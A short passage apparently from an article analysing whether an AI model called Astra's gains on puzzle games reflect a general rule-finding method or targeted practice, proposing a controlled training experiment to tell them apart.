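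TNW also reported that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. If Astra had learned a general method for unfamiliar problems, we might expect wider gains. The lack of improvement is more consistent with targeted practice on puzzle games, although the index may measure abilities that a general method wouldn't improve.

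The rise is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can only retrieve stored solutions to whole puzzles, but it doesn't show whether they combine familiar parts or have learned a more general procedure for finding rules. To test this, a company could train two otherwise identical models, giving only one practice on games about pushing objects, and compare them on games about reflections. The extra practice should improve results on the reflection games if it taught the model a general procedure, but make little difference if performance depends on coverage.
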